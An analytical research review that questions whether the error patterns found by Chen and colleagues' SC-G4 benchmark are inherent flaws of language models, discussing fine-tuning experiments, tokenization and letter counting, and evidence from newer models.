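Suppose a model denies 8% of invented things and 2% of real ones before training, then 55% of invented things and 50% of real ones afterwards. Its score on the SC-G4 pattern would rise sharply, but its discernment would fall from six percentage points to five. Chen and colleagues report no test on matching questions about real things, so their results cannot show whether discernment improved.

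Two results give reason for doubt. After training on the random split, the model rejected over half of the questions in this pattern with replies like "There is no…", yet the judge accepted only 31% of its answers. If both figures refer to the same 106 test questions, the judge marked at least 20 denials wrong. Perhaps the judge wanted more detail, the model denied the wrong part of the question, or the thing it denied did exist. Reading those answers would show which explanation is right.

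Correct answers on popular information fell from 17 to 11 in the random split and from 19 to 13 in the topic split. A habit of denial would lower the score here, because these questions ask for obscure facts about real subjects. But a drop of six could be chance, and the score didn't fall in the difficulty split. Counting the denials among the wrong answers would be an easy way to check whether denial explains the drop.

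### Why this is weak evidence of an inherent limit

Llama 2-Chat 7B was a weak model even in 2024, and the patterns came from a different model's errors. The experiment tests whether a small model can learn to answer questions that are hard for GPT-4, but it does not show whether GPT-4 would stop failing them if it were fine-tuned too.

The training sets were small too. The random split had about 60 items per pattern, and each text manipulation item combined several operations. A person who had never seen the alphabet reversed might learn the rule from 60 examples, but a model that has to work out spellings from tokens may need thousands.

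The lack of progress on some patterns is to be expected, since even a very capable model would have gained little. Questions about popular information and time periods mostly test recall of particular facts, and training on other facts doesn't supply the missing ones. For example, a model wouldn't learn which band Ray Cooper toured with in 1989 from questions about Karpov's career.

The form of the training answers may also have limited the model's performance. In the random split, the gold answers used for training averaged 49 tokens, compared with 77 for GPT-4's responses to the same questions. If annotators left out intermediate steps, the model may have learned to state results without working them out, which would make errors more likely in a task with several operations.

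Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the small amount of training data may explain the lack of improvement, and that more data or better techniques might resolve the errors. They give this caveat too little weight in their conclusion, where they again suggest inherent flaws in the models' architecture or original training data.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

An older method gives such experiments a clearer structure. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, started from a model that does well on an ordinary test and badly on a "challenge" test designed to expose a weakness. They fine-tuned the model on a small number of challenge examples, then gave it both tests again. They distinguish three outcomes:

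1. The gap closes, and the model still does well on the ordinary test. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model had no deeper difficulty.
2. Neither score changes. The challenge has probably exposed a real weakness of this type of model.
3. The score on the ordinary test falls, whatever happens on the challenge test. The two tests differ in some way that makes learning one harmful to the other.

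They tested this on the task used in Adversarial NLI, where a model decides whether one statement follows from another. One challenge set added the words "and true is true" to a statement, which misled the models even though it didn't change the meaning. After training on 100 such examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the original training data, one model recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy and still did well on the ordinary test. This was the first outcome.

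Training barely helped with misspelled words, even with a version of the model that processed words letter by letter as well as whole. For SC-G4, this means that an error involving letters isn't enough to identify tokens as the cause, because a model with access to letters may still handle them badly.

A challenge set on numerical reasoning produced the third outcome because the test was flawed. One model closed the gap after 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than" in the second statement, and that 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three simple rules of this sort were enough to score above 80%. The model had learned the test's regularities, which made it less accurate on other data.

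The same thing happened with Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for BiDAF but lowered its ordinary score, probably because the model learned to ignore the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for questions about tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on altered items but worsened them on the original tests.

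This scheme does not settle how to interpret the main result on SC-G4. The improvement on non-existent things could be a partial case of the first outcome or an example of the third. Telling them apart requires an ordinary test before and after training, which Chen and colleagues do not report. Liu and colleagues also warn that their method is uninformative when most challenge items share one label, because the model just learns that label. This warning may apply to SC-G4, since "no such thing exists" comes close to being such a label.

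Most of the other seven patterns resemble the second outcome, but the interpretation of that outcome is hard to apply to them. The models in the 2019 study did well on ordinary items of the same task, so they had only the added difficulty left to learn. Llama 2-Chat had no such starting point on SC-G4. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of training examples to see whether more examples would change the result.

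### Training models on their own failures

Later studies used failures that came from the model they trained. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 1,000 of the questions that AutoDetect had written for them, with GPT-4's reference answers. They then used existing benchmarks as the test. One of the six was the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. For that model they also compared AutoDetect with Self-Instruct, a standard way of generating varied training questions without looking for weaknesses, and with OPRO, which repeatedly searches for questions that the model fails:

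| Benchmark | Before training | Self-Instruct | OPRO | AutoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 32.3% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 42.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.9% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.4% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 18.7% |

This model can learn from a small set of examples, so its poor progress on SC-G4 is harder to blame on the size of the training set alone. Training on untargeted questions produced about a third of the gain on IFEval, and targeting may account for the rest. The evidence for programming is weaker because HumanEval has only 164 problems, and AutoDetect leads Self-Instruct by about seven.

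OPRO provoked failures more often than AutoDetect in instruction-following and programming, but its questions were less useful for training. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to OPRO repeatedly exploiting the same few weaknesses. A high failure rate, which Self-Challenge uses to choose its patterns, is therefore a poor guide to what will help a model improve.

Repeated rounds of AutoDetect produced smaller gains. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat gained 9.0 points on IFEval in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.7 in the third. The gains were also smaller for a stronger model, Llama-3-70B, which improved by 2.2 points on IFEval and 0.2 on GSM8K, where it already scored above 92%.

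Training seems to help a model more when it uses the model's own failures, though another model's failures can also help. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat 7B improved more from questions based on its own failures than from those based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. This is another reason GPT-4's patterns may have suited Llama poorly. But *Beyond Static Rules* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder improved consistently after training on 1,580 questions based on Gemma-3's weaknesses in turning requests into database queries.

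*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test of targeting. It diagnosed four open models in finance and law using rubrics, which are lists of separate requirements an answer must meet. CRAFT grouped about 20,000 requirements into a tree of capabilities, from broad to narrow, and found the branches where each model failed most. A generator then wrote 40 prompts for each weak branch, and a stronger model answered them. For comparison, the same procedure produced training sets of the same size from randomly chosen prompts in the same field, and from EvalTree, which groups whole prompts instead of requirements.

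Every method had a target of 1,000 examples, and the tests were 13 benchmarks not used in the diagnosis. CRAFT had the best average in finance for all four models and in law for three of them. For the fourth, its law score was within the normal variation of the best alternative.

This is better evidence that diagnosis helps, because the random set controls for extra practice in the same field. However, the reported variation covers only repeated answers from a finished model, not repeated training, which could change the order of methods with similar scores. The random set also lacked both the tree and the targeting, so adding a set drawn from random branches of the tree would help separate their effects. The tests measure finance and law in general, so they don't show whether the particular weaknesses disappeared.

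### ProbeLLM's training experiment

Huang and colleagues did test for that. They used reinforcement learning to train two models on a mix of questions the models had failed under ProbeLLM and questions they had answered correctly, which were included to keep the models from forgetting what they could already do. Each model attempted every question eight times, and GPT-5.2 gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

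Performance on other failures that ProbeLLM had found improved as the training set grew to 150 or 200 questions, then fell slightly. Scores on samples from the ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. This is close to the first outcome that Liu and colleagues describe. Huang and colleagues suspect that the later decline came from too many similar failures, which fits the result for OPRO.

The choice of test questions probably exaggerates the gain. The model had failed most of them before fine-tuning, and a model that answers with some randomness will get a few right on a second try. This effect would not grow with the size of the training set, so it cannot explain the whole pattern. But ProbeLLM's local search produces several versions of the same question, and if some were in the training set and others in the test, the model could raise its score by learning one answer. GPT-5.2 also wrote many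 of the questions and supplied the rewards, so a model that learned to repeat GPT-5.2's mistakes would appear to improve.

Keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split would remove the second problem. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated search for unsafe behaviour, goes further and recommends that researchers run a new search for failures after training, starting from seeds they had set aside. It also recommends checking both ordinary tasks and excessive refusal. The experiment with Llama 2-Chat lacked only the check for excessive refusal.

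### Reinforcement learning on problems written for a weakness

Reinforcement learning has an awkward limitation here, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. In GRPO, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues used, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) ÷ standard deviation of all rewards

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the scores are zero and no attempt is reinforced.

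In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model's persistent failures to guide the writing of easier problems. They first trained the model on a set of mathematics problems and noted those on which its success rate never reached 50% and was falling. A larger model identified the concepts involved, such as the properties of equilateral triangles, and recombined them into new problems. Topics with more failures received more new problems. Another model supplied the answers, and the researchers kept only problems that the model being trained solved some of the time, for example in 25% to 75% of attempts.

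After further training with 40,000 of these problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7% after the same number of extra steps on the original problems. The gain for a 32-billion-parameter model was 7.7 points. These averages depend heavily on two tests from the AIME competition, which has only 30 problems a year, and they use a single attempt at each problem. Liang and colleagues also report AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts, and using those gives a steadier estimate:

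| Model | Average gain with one AIME attempt | Average gain with 32 AIME attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 10.0 points | 8.3 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 14 billion parameters, writing and answering its own problems | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |

In the last row, the model did every step itself, which is closest to the idea behind Self-Challenge, and the gain almost disappears. Liang and colleagues think the problems it wrote were not hard enough for the more advanced tests. The larger gains relied on other models to write and answer the problems.

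The comparison in the first three rows also mixes the effect of targeting weaknesses with that of adding new problems, because the models trained for weaknesses saw 40,000 new problems while the others repeated old ones. To isolate the effect of targeting, Liang and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they selected 40,000 problems from an existing collection, either at random or by similarity to the 7-billion-parameter model's failures. The targeted set led to higher accuracy. The model soon solved the random problems every time and then learned nothing more from them.

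Training with the new problems also enabled this model to solve more of the problems it had consistently failed than training on the original set alone. The gain was largest in intermediate algebra, at 20%, and was about 5% in geometry and precalculus. The original problems were still part of the training, but the model practised each one only a quarter as often, so extra repetition does not explain the improvement.

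### Failures that survive training

Some failures remain after much more training than Llama 2-Chat received. For *GASP* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning three times and tested many saved versions from each run. They collected the problems that no version solved in 100 attempts, then removed any that two other models could solve. This left 146 problems, almost a quarter of the training set. These problems are more likely than the SC-G4 items to reflect a real limit, though it may apply only to this model and training method.

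*Where RL Breaks* (2026) offers evidence that the fine-tuning method matters. It reports that failures cluster around certain short phrases in a model's reasoning. Attempts that reach these phrases rarely succeed, so reinforcement learning has few correct attempts to reinforce, and the failures persist throughout training. Yet for nearly half of the questions with a failed attempt, the same model also produced a correct one, so it could already answer them.

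The proposed remedy is to train models on more ordinary text before reinforcement learning. Researchers searched pretraining data, the text from which models first learn language, for passages containing the troublesome phrases. They collected 35 million tokens, at most a thousandth of what developers typically use at this stage. Training on a collection based on the failures of one small model, OLMo2-1B, improved two models from another family by up to 2.4 points. One kind of training can therefore remove a weakness that another kind leaves in place, and Chen and colleagues tried only one kind.

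A model that trains indefinitely on problems it generates itself may stop improving. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes problems for another, typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces this kind of stagnation to the reward. If the problem writer is rewarded only for how often the solver succeeds or fails, it drifts towards artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. Self-Challenge has a similar incentive when it counts every failure in a pattern's favour, as the faulty railway puzzle showed. A fixed set of hard problems measures progress better because the writer cannot make it easier or more convoluted.

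### Telling the pattern from the format

A model that improves on new questions from a pattern may have learned the skill they require, or only the form of the questions and answers. The difference matters most for benchmarks like SC-G4, where one generator wrote both the training and test items from the same instructions.

Text manipulation would be the best place to test this, because code can write any number of items and grade the answers exactly. The target should be a current open-weights model that fails many such items, so that the weakness is its own. Researchers could train copies of it on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 items, with the working written out, and repeat each run several times. Control copies would train on equally many questions with the same topics and answer style but no letter operations. Every copy would then take five tests:

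| Test | What an improvement over the control copies would show |
|---|---|
| New items with the same operations and wording | The model learned the skill or the format |
| The same operations in requests written by people | The skill does not depend on the generator's wording |
| Operations absent from training, such as deleting every third letter | The model handles letters better in general |
| Similar-looking requests that need no change, such as sorting words already in order | The model reads the request instead of applying a habit |
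| Ordinary benchmarks | The training helped elsewhere, whereas a drop would be the third outcome |

If the model improves only on the first test, it has learned the format. If it improves on the first four and keeps its ordinary scores, training has removed much or all of the weakness. For a weakness involving non-existent things, the fourth test would consist of questions about real but obscure things.

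If fine-tuning on 10,000 examples made little difference, researchers could repeat it with a space between the letters of every word to test whether the model's errors came from how words are split into tokens or from difficulty carrying out the steps.

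## Which weaknesses remain in newer models

If GPT-4's error patterns are inherent "bugs", as Chen and colleagues suggested in 2024, they should still appear in models from 2025 and 2026. Rerunning SC-G4 on newer models would test this, but nobody seems to have published such a run. The evidence therefore has to come from other tests that resemble individual patterns, and it is much stronger for questions about letters than for the other patterns.

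### How tokens hide letters

Suppose someone asks Google's Gemma 4 31B how many letters there are in "undeclared". The word goes through these steps:

1. Software splits it into three tokens, "unde", "cl" and "ared".
2. The software replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Nothing in the number for "unde" shows that the token contains a "d", or that it has four letters.
3. The model looks up the embedding it has learned for each number and works only with these embeddings from then on.
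4. To answer, the model must have learned that the tokens have four, two and four letters, and it must add these up to get 10.

When Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma this word in *SyntaxBench*, it answered 11. It may have got the length of one token wrong, or it may have got all three lengths right and added them incorrectly. Only the first kind of error comes directly from tokenization.

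Models can learn how tokens are spelled, but ordinary text gives them little help. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, point out that people rarely write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. They express this as low mutual information between a word's letters, C, and the text around the word, X:

I(X; C) = E[ log( p(x, c) ÷ (p(x) p(c)) ) ]

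The value is zero when the surrounding text provides no information about the letters, and Cosma and colleagues argue that it is close to zero in practice. This can't be literally true. The word "strawberry" has only one spelling, so any text that helps to predict the word also helps to predict its letters. But their basic point doesn't depend on the formula. A model can learn to predict a word's token without ever seeing how the word is spelled.

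Cosma and colleagues trained small models on 19 artificial tasks, such as deleting a letter or reversing a word, using made-up vocabularies of 256 to about 33,000 words. The models learned to work with letters suddenly and late in training, and later still with larger vocabularies. When the researchers added a small component that gave the model access to the letters in each token, it learned early regardless of vocabulary size. This is good evidence that the delay occurs because tokens hide their letters from the model. The experiments also show that models can learn to spell without this access, but more slowly.

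*StochasTok* describes another remedy, varying how the software splits the same text while a model is learning language. Models trained this way learned details of spelling as well as the structure that models normally learn. The weakness therefore depends on a design choice that developers could change. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes the mechanisms inside a model that cause miscounting as poorly understood.

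### Counting and locating letters

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on strings of four to ten characters:

| Task | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often a letter appears | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Find the first position of a letter | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Find the last position of a letter | 63.1% | 32.4% |

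GPT-4o did far better at counting a letter in one word than on the counting items in SC-G4, where it scored 31%. The two results are compatible because an SC-G4 item can require checking every word in a sentence. If a model handles each word correctly 89.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get every word in a ten-word sentence right only about a third of the time. A low score on SC-G4 therefore doesn't mean a model can't count letters.

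Uzan and Pinter also looked for properties of words that predict errors. When the models counted a letter, the number of tokens in the word had almost no correlation with being correct (−0.05 on average). The correlations were stronger for the length of the word (−0.21) and the number of times the letter appeared (−0.31). When the models had to find a letter's first position, they did worse if the letter was inside a long token (−0.23). That fits the idea that tokens hide letters, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in correctness.

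Larni and colleagues attribute a larger role to tokens. They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included giving the length of a string. When the models did not write out their reasoning, they were right on 43 of 44 English words that formed a single token, such as "terminal", but on only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. However, words with that many tokens are usually long, so their length may explain the errors.

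A comparison with random strings is more informative, because Larni and colleagues matched their lengths to those of the English words. The random strings split into more tokens, with about 1.9 letters in each, compared with 3.2 for English. Most of the 197 comparisons showed no statistically clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. They would have been harder if having more tokens were the problem. Having fewer letters in each token seems to help, as it should if models have trouble identifying the letters inside a token.

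Larger models also did better. With four worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the correct length 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues had doubted that size would help with this kind of problem, because Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters all scored close to zero on text manipulation. But the SC-G4 items combine several operations, so a model could improve a lot at each operation and still fail nearly every item.

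The best-known question of this type asks how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading chatbots answered it correctly by November 2025 but still failed on slight variants. Gemini, for example, answered incorrectly when the word had an extra "r" and the question included a distracting remark in brackets. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen. The paper also presents signs that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If they did, a correct answer to it is poor evidence that a model can count letters.

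### Written-out reasoning and code

When tokens hide a word's letters, a model can first spell the word out, since a letter standing alone usually has its own token. Reasoning models can do this in the intermediate steps they write before answering. In SyntaxBench, they gave the correct length for 75% of the English words with six or more tokens, compared with 46.2% for models answering directly. The two groups contained different models, though, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

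Larni and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off in two models. For Gemma 4 31B it made almost no difference on the four easiest tasks, where the model already did well. For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect on recognising palindromes depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained:

| Worked examples | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
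| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the reasoning version recognised only 77% of the real palindromes, compared with 91% for the version without reasoning. The examples showed answers with no working, which may have made the model less likely to check letter by letter, but Larni and colleagues did not test this.

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used more practical tasks, such as reading a table or finding a route on a map drawn with text characters. Large reasoning models made fewer errors but had to write a lot of text to do so, and small models did badly. The paper also reports that scores rose with the amount of reasoning up to a point and then fell.

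Two tasks in SyntaxBench show what open models still get wrong. One asks for the smallest number of single-letter changes that would turn one string into another. Given four worked examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was right 89.0% of the time, but no other model scored above 43%. The other task gives a document of 200 to 500 words and asks for the text between two numbered character positions. On this task, gpt-oss-20b scored 6.75%, and no other model scored above 0.5%. Most people would also find this hard without a computer, because the English documents average 2,128 characters and a single counting error makes the answer wrong.

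One line of code can extract the text exactly, and Larni and colleagues recommend using code for both tasks, but the model still has to write the right program. *StringLLM* (2024) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on string tasks that they had to solve by writing code. On random strings, they were right only 14% to 22% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 67% to 74% and changed their average scores on general benchmarks by less than 1.5 points. This gain is much larger than Llama 2-Chat's on SC-G4, probably because the models had to learn which program to write rather than how to carry out the steps themselves.

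None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may answer most such questions correctly without code, but results for open models with up to 32 billion parameters can't establish that.

### Successive GPT and Mistral models

There are fewer dedicated tests for the other patterns, but a comparison by Huang and colleagues gives a broader view. They ran ProbeLLM, their automated search for failures, on four OpenAI models and four from the French company Mistral. The table gives the error rates on the questions that ProbeLLM generated from each starting benchmark:

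| Model | Date | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | TruthfulQA | Average | Groups of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 76% | 78% | 80% | 67% | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 71% | 57% | 65% | 57% | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 31% | 42% | 22% | 47% | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 27% | 21% | 25% | 41% | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B, first version | September 2023 | 86% | 72% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 16 |
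| Mistral 7B, later version | May 2024 | 81% | 65% | 87% | 77% | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 81% | 67% | 77% | 72% | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 59% | 60% | 49% | 60% | 57% | 16 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that newer models no longer fail in entire categories where older models did, and that the remaining failures are now in narrow specialist areas. Their main example is a group of GPT-5.2's failures on hyperfine splitting, a detail of the signals that chemists measure from unpaired electrons. They also mapped the failures, placing similar ones close together. Some groups on the map include failures from several generations of models, which they interpret as persistent weaknesses.

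The fall in error rates is large enough to be convincing. The Mistral models are all of similar size, so an increase in size alone can't explain their improvement. The OpenAI comparison is less like-for-like, because GPT-4o mini was smaller and cheaper than the leading models of its time.

The number of groups is weaker evidence. ProbeLLM asked 100 questions for each benchmark, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 16 groups came from about 300 failures and GPT-5.2's five came from about 114, or one group for every 19 failures and one for every 23. A clustering program usually finds fewer groups when it has fewer failures to sort, so the drop from 16 to five doesn't show that whole categories have disappeared. The count also depends on which model writes the questions. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, GPT-5.2's error rate was similar, at 32%, but its failures formed ten groups.

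The move towards specialist subjects may also be partly due to the method. ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions that the target model fails. A strong model fails few easy questions, so the search probably starts from harder, more specialised ones, and the local search then stays close to them. The finding may still be correct, but to confirm it, researchers would need to give all eight models the same questions, from basic to specialist, and see where each begins to fail.

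The groups that persist are also hard to interpret. Each model received different questions, so a persistent group means only that two models failed on similar material. Faulty questions could also contribute to these groups. In samples of ProbeLLM's output, annotators could not confirm 6.4% of the gold answers. If that share of all the gold answers were wrong, these errors could account for about 22% of GPT-5.2's failures, compared with 9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

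### Facts and false premises

Obscure facts remained a weakness in the models of 2025. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, compares ten models from that year on SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. Scores ranged from 14.5% for GLM-4.5-Air to 54.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same models all scored between 87% and 92% on MMLU, which tests academic subjects, so a high score there doesn't mean a model will answer questions about less common facts correctly. This is the closest recent evidence for GPT-4's pattern on popular information, although SimpleQA doesn't test whether a model substitutes a better-known answer for the right one.

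The pattern of errors about time periods also depends largely on whether a model knows obscure facts, so SimpleQA provides indirect evidence about it. However, SimpleQA doesn't show whether models confuse one year with another.

The SimpleQA scores in the GLM-4.5 report don't measure whether models recognise things that do not exist. They count only correct answers, so "I don't know" and an invented answer score the same. Huang and colleagues' TruthfulQA results are slightly more relevant, because the benchmark's questions invite people to repeat common misconceptions. OpenAI's models improved least on this benchmark, with the error rate falling from 67% to 41%, and GPT-5.2 did worse on it than on the other three. But a model could be good at resisting familiar myths and bad at noticing that the "Karpov Invitational" never took place, or the reverse.

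GPT-4o scored well below GPT-4 on SC-G4's questions about non-existent things, so newer models will not necessarily be better at this. Training a model to reason might help, by leading it to check whether the tournament existed, or hurt, by leading it to work out a plausible rule for the tournament in more detail. Researchers could find out by measuring how well the same model distinguishes invented things from real ones with reasoning switched on and off.

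### Logic and syntax

The logic pattern was never clearly a weakness, since GPT-4 answered 68% of those items correctly. Newer models are much better at multi-step reasoning, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the corrected physics benchmarks show. Those benchmarks don't test paradoxes, but a model that can solve hard physics problems should be able to follow the doubling and the prime numbers in the puzzle about the king's taxes, even if it overlooks that there is no fourth tax year.

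Models still make logical mistakes, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues list them as one of the main categories in ErrorAtlas. But ErrorAtlas pools the errors of many models, so it does not show how often a current model makes them.

The most relevant figures for syntax are from SuperGLUE, which tests language understanding. The OpenAI models' error rate on questions derived from SuperGLUE fell from 78% to 21%, the largest drop among the four benchmarks. This suggests that newer models understand sentences better, but SC-G4 tests more technical skills, such as listing the words grammatically linked to "iron gates".

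### What it means for a weakness to persist

In the simplest sense, a weakness remains if newer models fail the same items. Nobody can know whether this is true of any of the eight patterns without running SC-G4 on newer models. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because the models may have been trained on the items.

A weakness can also persist in the sense that a newer model makes the same kind of error on harder questions. GPT-4o could usually count a letter in one word but failed most of the counting items in SC-G4, so whether it had a weakness in counting depends on how hard the questions are. A benchmark builder can make almost any kind of error persist by making the questions hard enough, just as a person who can multiply two-digit numbers will eventually make mistakes with longer ones. This sense of "persist" is useful only if researchers state the level of difficulty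 and compare models at that level.

A workaround can prevent errors without removing their cause. A model that counts letters by running Python still receives tokens rather than letters, and may fail without Python. This weakness matters little to someone who uses the model with code, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding when to let the model answer without code.

The last two meanings apply to the eight patterns as follows:

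| Pattern | Same pattern at greater difficulty | Same mechanism with a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes, at least in open models with up to 32 billion parameters | Yes: tokens hide letters, but spelling words out or running code helps |
| Text manipulation | Probably, judging from related tasks on the same models | Yes, and code is the best workaround |
| Unusual patterns | Probably, where the task combines several operations on letters | Yes for those tasks, using code |
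| Popular information | Yes, in models from 2025 | Yes: the model lacks the fact, but it can search the web |
| Time periods | Probably, but without a direct test | Probably, using web search |
| Non-existent things | Unclear | Unclear, though a search may help to check the premise |
| Logic | Possibly on much harder problems, but probably not at the original level | No specific mechanism identified |
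| Syntax | Unclear | No specific mechanism identified |

Errors in counting and text manipulation come closest to what Chen and colleagues meant by a bug, because they result partly from how nearly all current models receive text. Even for these errors, "inherent" is too strong, since larger models make fewer of them and different ways of handling tokens can reduce them. No model can learn every fact, so if missing facts counted as bugs, every model and every person would have them.

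A new study could test all three meanings at modest cost. It would give current models the original SC-G4 items and new items of the same difficulty written from the same patterns. People would first remove faulty questions from both sets. A model that did much better on the original items would probably have seen them in training. Running both sets with and without code and web search would show which weaknesses the tools prevent.
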